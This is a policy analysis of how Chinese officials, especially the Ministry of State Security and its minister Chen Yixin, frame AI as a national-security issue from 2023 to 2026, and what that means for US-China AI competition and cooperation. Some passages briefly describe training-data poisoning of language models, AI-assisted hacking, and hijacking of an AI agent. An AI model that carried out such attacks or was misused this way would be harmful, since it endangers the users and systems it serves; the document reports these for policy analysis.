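# China's national security framing of artificial intelligence and its consequences for the US-China AI race

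## Chinese national security doctrine and the bodies that speak about AI

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. The Chinese Communist Party, which directs the state, defines national security to include its own hold on power, and puts that first. Chinese officials therefore warn both that chatbots and synthetic video can spread ideas the Party considers dangerous to its rule, and that China could fall behind the United States in AI. The choice between these descriptions, or framing, helps determine which ministry takes charge, what developers must test for, and whether Chinese and American officials can discuss dangers that both countries face.

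### The holistic approach to national security

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, set out the governing doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission. In the speech, which the government later published in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he named eleven fields of security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. AI was not on the list, though it clearly fits under "science and technology" and "information". Translators also call the doctrine the "comprehensive national security concept", and the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* calls it "total". The center explains that Xi wanted officials to treat non-military threats as seriously as foreign armies, reasoning that they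 could do as much harm as a defeat in war.

Some of the eleven fields rank above others. Xi called the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security, meaning the security of Party rule, the state system and the official ideology, the "fundamental task". The people are the stated purpose, but the work begins with the Party because, in the Party's view, nobody else can protect them. Jerker Hellström explains in Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, that by this reasoning no individual is safe if the regime is insecure. The National Security Law of 2015 also puts the state's power to govern first in its definition of security, ahead of territory and the people's welfare. When Xi later gave ten points on carrying out the doctrine, the first was the Party's absolute leadership over security work (China Daily, 2023). Under this doctrine,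 a chatbot's answer about Party history can be a national security matter even when no foreigner is involved.

AI reached the top of this system on 30 May 2023, when Xi chaired the commission's first meeting under the Party leadership chosen the previous autumn. The account published by China's State Council mentions AI in only part of one sentence, which says the country must "maintain political security, improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", and speed up work on a system for risk monitoring and early warning. The account gives no indication of which AI dangers the members had in mind, and its much-quoted phrase "worst-case and extreme scenarios" refers to national security as a whole.

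The idea was not new, either. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng had already described how official Chinese discourse framed AI as a security matter in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). The change by 2023 was the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, this success made Beijing anxious about losing ground to the United States and, separately, about ideology and regime security. The commission's sentence lists AI directly after political security, which fits the worry about the regime, though the order of items in a summary is weak evidence.

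### Anquan: "safety" or "security"

The Chinese word translated as "security" in that sentence is *anquan* (安全), which also means "safety". English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish the two, using "safety" for accidents and unforeseen behavior and "security" for deliberate attack or abuse. The commission's phrase can be read as an instruction to improve either the *security* governance or the *safety* governance of AI. The first reading brings to mind hackers, spies and hostile propaganda, which seem to be a job for police and intelligence officers. The second brings to mind unreliable systems and perhaps even loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it. Those problems seem to be a job for engineers.

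Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety" for the same Chinese word. The Chinese drafters titled a 2025 national standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) "Basic *security* requirements" in English. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), because the standard mainly covers accident prevention. Yet CSET's translator preferred "security" for an earlier official text, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. Both choices are defensible, but someone who reads only the English could conclude that Chinese policy had moved from security to safety in six years, even though the Chinese word had not changed.

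There is a real dispute behind the translation problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use "AI safety" in a sense that takes in international concerns, including existential risk. Alex Colville disputes the supposed convergence in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Colville points out that violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks in China's own standard, so that a Chinese company's pledge on *anquan* may be largely a pledge to keep political order. I<br>

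t may be that both are right, since the word is broad enough for a new concern to join the old one without displacing it.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the use of *anquan* and "safety" in Chinese and American official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang calculated which words occur near each term more often than expected by chance, using a moving 15-word window. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability", followed by "evaluation". In the American texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" and "reliability". They conclude that the two governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, and that this hinders coordination more than unwillingness does.

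Guo and Zhang's counts are too small to support so strong a conclusion. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 windows of the American texts, which a single use of the word would produce. "Stability" occurs in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or about nine uses. They also warn that policy texts describe an ideal of governance, not its enforcement. The Chinese half of the finding is better supported, since official writers do mention *anquan* alongside social order, though they also mention it alongside testing.

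### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency. Chinese uses the same term for "state security" and "national security", so its name could also be translated as "Ministry of National Security". Its officers hunt foreign spies and, as Decoding China notes, watch dissidents with foreign connections. The ministry's most visible role in AI policy is publicity, and it is not the regulator of AI services. In May 2023 the commission adopted guidelines on public education about national security, and by August the ministry was posting on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

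The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the regulatory power that the MSS lacks. It writes rules on online content, cybersecurity, data and privacy, and punishes companies that break them. Developers must file their models with it before a public launch. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes the CAC as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, answerable to both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. Xi led that commission until 2023, then reportedly handed it to Cai Qi, who is also a deputy head of the National Security Commission. China Media Project places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society's account is the better guide to the formal structure, but the propaganda connection helps explain how the CAC regulates, because it began with online content and censorship and took on its other responsibilities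 later.

The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, so its notices help determine which technology may leave China. The Foreign Ministry answers American statements and conducts diplomacy, but it does not regulate Chinese developers. The state news agency Xinhua carries official announcements, and *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Committee. *Global Times*, which belongs to *People's Daily*, prints sharper commentary.

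The documents these bodies publish vary widely in how binding they are. Laws and regulations carry the most weight because they create duties and penalties. They show what officials have the power to enforce, but officials may not use that power. CSET, for example, questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the generative AI standard are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

A minister's signed article, such as the one the state security minister published in September 2026, is good evidence of what a ministry's leaders want the Party to treat as urgent, though it is not binding. Chinese ministers rarely improvise on doctrine, so such an article is unlikely to stray far from the leadership's line, but it may also be a bid for a larger role.

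Social media posts require more caution as evidence of policy. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, examined 269 WeChat posts by the Ministry of State Security, on subjects ranging from academic exchanges to smart televisions and card games with "problematic maps". Purbrick judges that the ministry means to shock citizens into vigilance. The posts show what the ministry wants people to fear and report, but not which issues are strategic priorities. A newspaper editorial is usually even weaker evidence, unless *People's Daily* is restating a position that the leadership has already taken.

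The Chinese government writes its white papers for readers at home and abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. But it released its first white paper on national security, in May 2025, with a short English abstract instead of a full translation. Foreign readers who relied on the abstract saw much less than Chinese officials did.

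### Securitization and race framing

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. According to E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory*, it requires a speaker with authority, something under threat (the "referent object"), and an audience that accepts the claim. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". As a successful case, the chapter cites French president François Hollande, who declared that France was "at war" after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ordered a state of emergency.

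This theory fits China awkwardly because it assumes that leaders need permission to suspend normal politics. The Party needs no such permission, and censorship makes it hard to tell whether the public agrees. Zeng therefore widens the audience, arguing that the central government uses security language to mobilize local governments, companies and intellectuals as well as the public. Outsiders can then at least look for signs of success in the effort and money that follow. Zeng also expects a drawback, since an inward-looking, nationalist technology policy could damage the AI industry that the government wants to build. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* notes that securitization can also happen without any speech, when officials simply handle an issue as a threat. By these standards, the commission's sentence of May 2023 is at most a beginning. The commission put AI on the security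 agenda, but it did not call AI a threat to survival, and it asked for better governance, which is hardly an exceptional measure.

Race framing is the claim that AI development is a contest which one country will win and the other will lose. It differs from the view that AI is dangerous to social order, and a government can hold either view without the other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the rhetoric of a race from an actual race and saw risks in both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

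Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. This is a serious objection to the claim that both governments are racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance. It has less force against a weaker version of the claim, because China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI by the time Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, and Zeng finds real anxiety in Beijing after ChatGPT and in Washington after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. China may also come to feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it is already doing so.

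### Effects on safety and cooperation

Whenever either government frames AI in these ways, we can ask whether the framing raises or lowers safety investment and whether it helps or hinders cooperation between China and the United States. Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that go into making AI systems less dangerous rather than more capable.

China's security framing of AI has an uncertain effect on testing. Officials may fund more testing if they fear the technology, or cut it short if they fear a rival. Formal models of competition predict the second outcome under some conditions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that American politicians already use the race with China to argue for light regulation. The effect on cooperation is just as uncertain. If both governments consider AI dangerous, they have a reason to talk, but talks are harder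 when a security service suspects every foreign contact. Reuters, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns.

Evidence of a change in safety investment would be a change in budgets, staff, computing power set aside for tests, or the time developers spend testing before a release. A new testing requirement would also count if developers obeyed it. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", analysts have to sort spending on it by the danger it addresses. A company that hires people to check a chatbot's answers about Taiwan is spending on *anquan*, but their work does nothing to stop a system from escaping its operators' control. Friendly or hostile language alone proves little about cooperation, so the evidence there is whether officials and researchers hold or cancel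 meetings, sign agreements, exchange test results and warn each other of accidents.

Showing that the security framing led to a measure is harder than finding either one, because the Party's leaders deliberate in secret and a single event can produce both. ChatGPT, for example, alarmed Chinese officials and also gave them a new kind of product to regulate. Dates can also be misleading. China's first rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than three months after the commission's meeting, but the meeting did not start them, because the CAC had published a draft in April, seven weeks before the commission met. The meeting may still have sped up or changed the rules. The case for an effect is stronger when an official with authority over a measure adopts it after the framing appears and gives the framing as the reason. Even that official may be defending a decision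 made on other grounds, so it helps to check whether governments or companies that never used the framing took the same step.

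## The Ministry of State Security's AI warnings, 2023 to spring 2026

The Ministry of State Security opened its WeChat account on 31 July 2023. The ministry wrote in its first post the next day, "The entire society must mobilize against espionage!", according to Bloomberg's *China's Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown* (2023). It later published most of its warnings about AI there, often with a similar appeal for public help.

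### The WeChat campaign

The ministry cited a recently revised Counter-Espionage Law and called on all parts of society to form a "people's defense line", according to The Soufan Center's *Declassified Intelligence as a Foreign Policy Tool in Great Power Competition* (2024). The US State Department objected within a day, saying that encouraging citizens to spy on each other was "of great concern", as Ching reported in *US Voices Concerns Over China's Counterespionage Push* (2023).

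Purbrick thinks the ministry also wanted to improve its image. Most ordinary Chinese feared it and knew little about how it worked, and its warnings had traditionally gone to Party cadres and officials. On WeChat it could tell stories to everyone. One post in August 2025, for example, described a researcher who was arrested after selling classified data to a foreign spy, and a volunteer for a biology magazine who was rewarded for reporting a suspicious request to the ministry's hotline. Several of the AI posts also feature a foreign enemy and a citizen who has to stay alert, but others involve no spies.

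### The first warnings about AI, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, the minister, Chen Yixin, discussed AI in an article on cyber risks for the official journal of the CAC, the internet regulator. His main concern was critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which power, finance, transport and similar services depend. Chen called its vulnerability the "biggest hidden risk" and said that attackers outside China had made this infrastructure a key target, as Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. He treated AI mainly as an instrument of cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to change what a population believes and how it reasons, for strategic ends. The article's title, "Strengthening National Security Governance in the Digital Era", suggests that Chen expected officials, not the general public, to deal with these risks.

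On 16 November 2023 the ministry published an article devoted to AI. Its title was "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence", according to *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. Xi and US President Joe Biden had met in San Francisco the day before. A Chinese statement after the meeting listed AI governance among the areas where the two governments would cooperate, as Cai noted in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*.

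The ministry listed the risks of AI as data theft, cyberattacks, economic disruption, data poisoning and military dangers, according to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). Most of these involve an enemy. The ministry wrote that AI could help hackers launch covert attacks on chosen targets at any time, and that autonomous weapons could help attackers conceal where a strike came from. Data poisoning means planting malicious data in an AI system's training data so that the system later malfunctions. The ministry's examples were a smart car that causes an accident and media content that stirs up negative public feeling.

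The ministry also described an economic risk that could arise from AI's ordinary success, without any enemy or foreign propaganda. It called AI an "efficient substitute" for some human labor and said this could affect economic security, social security and "even political security". It presumably had in mind that people who lose their jobs may turn against the government, which would endanger Party rule.

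The ministry proposed clearer privacy and data laws, global governance, international exchanges, and more modern security agencies as remedies. It asked companies and individuals in the AI industry to be more security-conscious. It also wanted China to seize the "strategic initiative" in developing AI, which is competitive language but does not explicitly describe a race. How alarmed the ministry sounds depends partly on the translation. In Global Times' version, AI was "very likely" to alter the national security landscape profoundly, in Akin's it was "likely" to, and in Cai's it "may".

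Some later press coverage overlooked this article. In *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, the Romanian outlet Antena 3, relying on the Financial Times, wrongly called Chen's long September 2026 article on AI the ministry's first public statement on the subject, which had come almost three years earlier. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, correctly describes the 2026 article as the ministry's fullest statement, not its first. It may, however, be the first article mainly about AI that Chen signed.

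On 15 October 2024, the ministry warned about the everyday use of AI. It said that tools that generate conversation and text can collect, store and leak personal information, and may even infer secrets from data about people who do confidential work, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024). This risk begins with careless users, who can avoid it by keeping sensitive material out of such tools.

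The ministry continued this theme in June 2026, when it warned about "AI relay platforms", intermediaries that sell access to many companies' models through one service. Some keep and resell users' data, or send it abroad without the required security assessment, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. The ministry asked for stronger oversight of the platforms and more caution from their customers.

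### Three posts of 2025

The post of 16 July 2025 focused much more on foreigners. The ministry warned that AI could become a "hidden weapon" in the wrong hands, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). It said that "hostile foreign forces" had already used deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video) to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic. It also accused certain Western countries of using large numbers of social media accounts to inflame arguments over gender and labor disputes. Neither Global Times nor Observador's *China alerta para "riscos para a segurança nacional"* (2025) reports a specific fake video, so outsiders cannot check the deepfake accusation.

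The ministry warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use accidentally leaked personal details to recruit or subvert people. It cited a software fault that had let some users of a foreign AI model see other people's chat titles and, in some cases, their names and payment addresses. The ministry considered AI-generated rumors most dangerous in the early stages of "sensitive social incidents", when emotions run high and reliable information is scarce. It told readers to be more vigilant and get better at telling true from false. This advice would help against a forged video, but readers have no way of knowing whether an angry post about unpaid wages comes from a real worker or a foreign agent.

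The ministry's post of 5 August 2025 was about polluted training data and hardly mentioned spies. It warned that much of the text used to train AI models is false, invented or biased. Citing research, it said that a share of false text as small as 0.01 percent can increase harmful outputs by 11.2 percent (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025). It also described "recursive pollution", in which a model generates falsehoods, people publish them, and developers train the next model on them, so that errors accumulate. The ministry listed market manipulation, public panic and dangerous medical mistakes as possible results.

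Zou's report does not name the research behind the ministry's figures. The figures also lack details needed to judge them, such as which model the researchers tested and whether 11.2 percent is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. They probably come from an experiment that Daniel Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, in which they trained small language models on data containing traces of medical misinformation. If so, the ministry applied a genuine but narrow finding to AI in general.

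The ministry wanted officials to supervise data sources under existing law. It also wanted risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. Of its AI posts, this one came closest to calling for safety investment, because developers would need staff and computing power to carry out its proposals. The ministry itself promised only to work with other agencies.

Zou quotes two Chinese academics on data pollution. Zhang Xi, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, cited a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. Zhang also counted content contrary to "core socialist values" as poison, such as separatist material about Tibet produced by foreign models. A developer who followed this advice would remove forbidden political opinions along with false medical records. Shen Yang, of Tsinghua University, said that malicious manipulation of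 data is usually isolated and not a coordinated conspiracy, which fits poorly with the organized foreign campaign the ministry had described in July.

On 26 December 2025, the ministry again said that foreign forces had made deceptive videos to manipulate public opinion and cause panic in China, according to Singh's *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security* (2025). The statement added little to the July post.

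### Chen's articles on technological rivalry

Chen's own articles increasingly concerned competition between states. In a CAC magazine in September 2025, he wrote that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity came from countries that suppress its technology industry and block its international cooperation. He accused them of "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony", according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). Chen named no country in the passages Jiang quotes, but the reference to the world's largest "hacker empire" almost certainly means the United States. He described AI as leading a new technological revolution, and he responded to the rivalry by calling for China to develop its own core technologies, protect its infrastructure and improve its means of retaliating against sanctions.

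His next major article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on 15 April 2026, twelve years to the day after Xi's speech on the holistic approach to national security. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) highlighted a passage on the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, and concluded that the conflict had badly alarmed Beijing.

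Chen's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) is mainly about balancing economic development with security, and about six "struggles", against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades. Only one sentence covers military AI. In it, Chen writes that in Iran, AI combined intelligence, supported decisions, identified targets, assisted combat and shaped perceptions, and that this had shown the world AI's enormous influence on "the future form of warfare and even on human civilization". Just before that sentence, he describes technological competition between the great powers as having entered a period of "close-quarters combat".

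This strongly worded sentence is the closest Chen came in these years to framing AI as a race. But he does not predict a winner, and a single sentence is thin evidence of a new policy on military AI. His practical demands are easier to interpret. As part of the struggle against blockades, he calls for faster AI research, a stronger AI industry and wider use of AI, so that China can make for itself what other countries will not sell it. He also wants AI to drive the modernization of the state security agencies' own technology. Party officials at 华中科技大学, a university in Wuhan, reprinted the whole article for political study in the bulletin *理论学习参考* ("Reference for Theoretical Study", 2026).

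### Additions and omissions

The ministry had named most of its AI dangers by the end of 2023. Its later warnings mainly blamed foreigners for these dangers and, in 2026, added an example from a real war. The shift toward blaming foreigners is clearest in its warnings about work. In November 2023 the ministry worried that AI might replace workers and so disturb political security. By July 2025 it presented labor disputes as a subject that foreigners exploit with AI. It seems to have dropped the worry about replacement, although AI had become much more capable in between.

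The ministry also changed the remedies it proposed. In 2023 it recommended international exchanges and technology cooperation, but in its 2025 posts, as reported, it asked for vigilance or better control of data at home. The minister, Chen, still called for cooperation in his articles. In *Qiushi*, for instance, he supported dialogue between the great powers to manage their differences, and work with other governments on security. Officials could therefore read that China wanted to talk, while the public mostly read about foreign plots.

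In these warnings, the ministry never mentions loss of control or human extinction, and it never proposes slowing AI development. When it wrote about autonomous weapons in 2023, it was concerned with hidden attackers and longer reach, and did not raise the possibility that a weapon might disobey its operators. Press summaries of the posts may have left out a passing remark, but the full text of Chen's *Qiushi* article does not raise these subjects either, apart from a vague reference to the potential risks of frontier technology. These omissions are weak evidence about the Chinese government as a whole, because a counterintelligence agency looks for human adversaries and other Chinese bodies deal with technical failures.

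### Threat assessment or social control

The warnings can be read as a straightforward threat assessment. The mechanisms they describe are mostly plausible, since people do paste confidential material into chatbots, and forged videos can spread faster than corrections. Foreign agencies also try to recruit Chinese citizens, and Purbrick points out that the American Central Intelligence Agency released two polished recruitment videos aimed at them in May 2025. On this reading, the ministry, like many countries' security services, is warning the public about methods it sees in its own cases.

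The posts also train people to watch each other. China Media Project describes a ministry video about an employee, "Dong", who resented his performance reviews and leaked shipping data to foreigners. The moral is partly that a disgruntled colleague may be a security risk. An AI-generated presenter in ministry uniform tells the story. The presenter's badge number, 012339, includes the number of the ministry's hotline for reporting suspects. The ministry apparently used a synthetic person to gain the public's trust, although the same campaign also warned about synthetic people.

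The two readings are compatible, because a warning can be accurate and still help the state control people. One test is whether the advice would reduce the danger. The posts on leaky tools and polluted data do fairly well, because users can keep secrets out of chatbots and developers can clean their data whether or not a spy is involved. The July post does worse, because it offers no way to tell foreign manipulation from genuine complaints and gives officials a reason to treat complaints as manipulation. The control reading therefore fits the deepfake and rumor posts best, and Chen's articles least, since he was writing for officials who already had the power to act.

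Purbrick thinks the campaign as a whole aims both to teach and to instill suspicion of the United States and the West. If it succeeds, it will probably make cooperation on AI harder below the level of governments. The ministry's posts describe academic exchanges as places where foreign spies recruit, which gives Chinese AI researchers who take the posts seriously a reason to avoid foreign colleagues, including those who work on preventing accidents. There is no good measure of how many researchers have done so.

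## The state security minister's article of September 2026

Chen Yixin published the Ministry of State Security's fullest statement on AI on 13 September 2026. It appeared on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that belongs to the CAC, the internet regulator. Chen argues throughout for both a "security barrier" around AI and the technology's "orderly development", the two aims named in the title. He sets out eight points drawn from Xi's statements on AI, then six risks and seven measures.

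Chen probably finished the article weeks before it was posted on WeChat. It also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), which suggests an August issue, and he dates his usage statistics to June. The post appeared a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on slowing AI development, but Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported no sign of coordination with the American appeals. Chen or his editors may still have chosen the day of the post with the coming summit in mind. Xi and US President Donald Trump were to meet in Washington on 24 September, and officials expected to discuss AI risks before then.

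### The "main arena" and the points taken from Xi

In David Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen opens by calling AI the "main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. The opening paragraph in Chinese, which the business outlet Caixin printed, uses more vivid terms for the two arenas, *zhu zhanchang* (主战场), literally "main battlefield", and *xin saidao* (新赛道), "new racetrack". These terms are weak evidence that Chen thinks of AI as a war or a race, because Chinese officials also speak of a "main battlefield" in campaigns against poverty, and investors call almost any promising market a *saidao*. The order of his argument is better evidence, since he mentions rivalry before any danger.

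The minister never says what winning would mean or that one country will take everything. Among the points from Xi, the closest to such a claim is a remark that those who seize the opportunities of new industries such as AI will "grasp the pulse of the times".

The eight points begin with AI's strategic importance, the policy for developing it, and the values that should guide it. Little of this is Chen's own. He introduces the points with phrases about a leap in Chinese science and productivity and about winning the initiative in global competition. Xi used those phrases at an October 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, according to a Xinhua collection of his remarks on AI. The development policy (mobilize resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology, put applications first) comes from an April 2025 Politburo session, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting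 healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported. The passage on values, about the well-being of all humanity, is also close to Xi's wording.

Such borrowing is normal in a Chinese minister's article and protects the writer, but it means the opening pages reveal little about the ministry's own view of AI. The discussion of risks is more informative, because Chen had to choose which dangers to include and whom to blame for them.

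### The six risks

Chen's article numbers six risks, all of which the Chinese financial site JRJ reprinted at length, but some press reports give fewer. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* mentions five scenarios in its headline. Infobae, translating the New York Times, describes four, leaving out technological monopoly and the disruption of social governance. Leaving out the disruption of social governance matters more, because it is the only risk Chen describes without mentioning foreigners.

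**Political security.** Chen puts this first. He writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and "smart water armies" (automated accounts that pose as ordinary commenters) to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk. He says they aim to stir up antagonism and wage cognitive warfare, and that this "directly" threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. Political security means the security of Party rule, so Chen is presenting a threat to the regime's survival, which is the first step in securitization. This goes further than the National Security Commission did in 2023, when it only asked for better governance of AI. Headlines saying that AI itself could threaten the Party omit that Chen attributes the threat to people who misuse it.

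To show how far AI has spread, Chen reports that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that these products processed over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than most people could read, so much of the traffic presumably comes from companies and automated programs. These figures do not measure how many forgeries foreigners make, since a forger abroad would not need a Chinese AI product. Chen gives no example of such a forgery in this passage.

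**Cyberattacks.** Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking. He writes that AI now finds software flaws on an industrial scale and that some countries and organizations can automatically link those flaws into a path of attack and carry out complex intrusions. Attackers therefore need less skill and money, he says, which puts China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either model against China.

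Chen and Western governments agree most closely on this risk. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for flaws and had found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, Chen is right that the barrier has fallen, but the case also shows that threats can come from China as well as target it. Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure.

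**Espionage and leaks.** Chen describes two ways secrets leave China. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI-powered web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users with little security awareness also enter sensitive material into foreign AI products, which send it abroad. Chen also warns about the "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in the first half of 2026. Because OpenClaw can act on a user's computer, an outsider who takes control of it may also gain control of the device.

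Better awareness would not stop every leak. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had passed its users' queries on to Claude, including surveillance video linked to the Chinese military. If that is true, even careful users who chose a Chinese product would have sent their data to an American company. The ministry knew of this kind of problem, because it had warned in June about intermediaries that resell access to models. In the passage on leaks, however, the minister mainly blames foreign spies and careless citizens.

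On technological monopoly, Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using their lead in AI theory, model design and computing power to hold others back. He says they do this "in the name of" national security, through company blacklists, technology controls, domination of industry standards and closed-source systems. He argues that this splits global supply chains and makes development more unequal. He names no country but almost certainly means the United States, which is also how Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境* reads the passage.

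This danger comes from other governments' policies rather than from anything AI systems do. China can reduce it only by building its own technology or persuading those governments to relent. Bloomberg notes that Chen is echoing a July 2026 speech in which Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security. The objection also applies to China, whose doctrine extends national security to culture and ecology. Chen himself treats rumors, trade secrets and industry standards as matters for a security minister. American chip controls arguably harm other countries more than China's broad doctrine does, but both countries define national security just as loosely.

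**Social governance.** Chen warns that opaque algorithms and "poisoned" data may amplify existing prejudice, and that misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust. He adds that responsibility for automated decisions is hard to assign, and that laws, ethical principles and regulators keep falling behind because AI develops so fast. These concerns are not specific to China. The ministry's 2023 worry that AI would replace workers would fit here, but Chen does not mention it under any of the six risks.

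Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he says AI went from a supporting part to a "key role". He lists the same five military uses of AI as in his April *Qiushi* article. The danger he sees is that an enemy's military AI will be better than China's. He does not discuss mistaken targets or malfunctioning weapons.

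### The seven measures

The first measure is the Party's overall leadership. Chen wants to keep the principles that the Party controls the internet and data, and to use its leadership to govern AI more effectively, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. This measure follows directly from a doctrine that puts political security first, and it doesn't specify what companies should test.

Chen then asks government departments to work together and to build AI security into their security work in other fields. He also wants a platform for supervising AI security, with better monitoring and early warning, and regular official guides to the risks for companies and government offices. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also called for stronger security reviews. These measures are the most likely to produce safety investment, since someone would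 have to build the platform and carry out the reviews. But the accounts of the article don't mention a budget, staffing, a deadline or which agency would run the platform. The CAC already regulates public AI services, but a platform that covered every field of security would give other bodies, including Chen's ministry, a reason to take part.

The fourth measure is faster innovation. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Chen wants more research on the basic principles of AI, computing chips, and the software that developers use to build and run models. He also wants national and local pools of data, and quicker work on the network that sends computing tasks from China's crowded east to data centers in the west. Although little of this is security work in the usual sense, Chen includes it because he treats dependence on foreign technology as a security risk.

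The remaining measures are new laws, public education and international cooperation. The laws would cover research, development, use and supervision. On cooperation, China Daily reports Chen as saying that China will "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers" and work for open rules and shared results. He calls AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up.

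Much of this program was already official policy. At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi had asked for superiority in AI, better Chinese chips and software, new laws and more monitoring of risks, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A new AI law or more spending on chips after September 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that Chen's article influenced policy. The creation of the supervision platform would be better evidence, provided that officials had not planned it before the article appeared.

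### Faster development and tighter control

Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* describes a "dual approach" in which China wants faster AI development and tighter control of its risks. In the points he takes from Xi, Chen addresses the tension between these goals by calling innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Xinhua's commentary on Xi's July speech reported that he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Neither formula specifies what an official should do when a security review would delay a launch.

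Many of Chen's demands are compatible with one another. Keeping civil servants from entering secrets into foreign chatbots does not slow chip research. Some controls may even speed up Chinese development, since an office that gives up a foreign product becomes a customer for a Chinese one. Making its own chips also leaves China less exposed to export controls, so domestic chip production serves both security and development.

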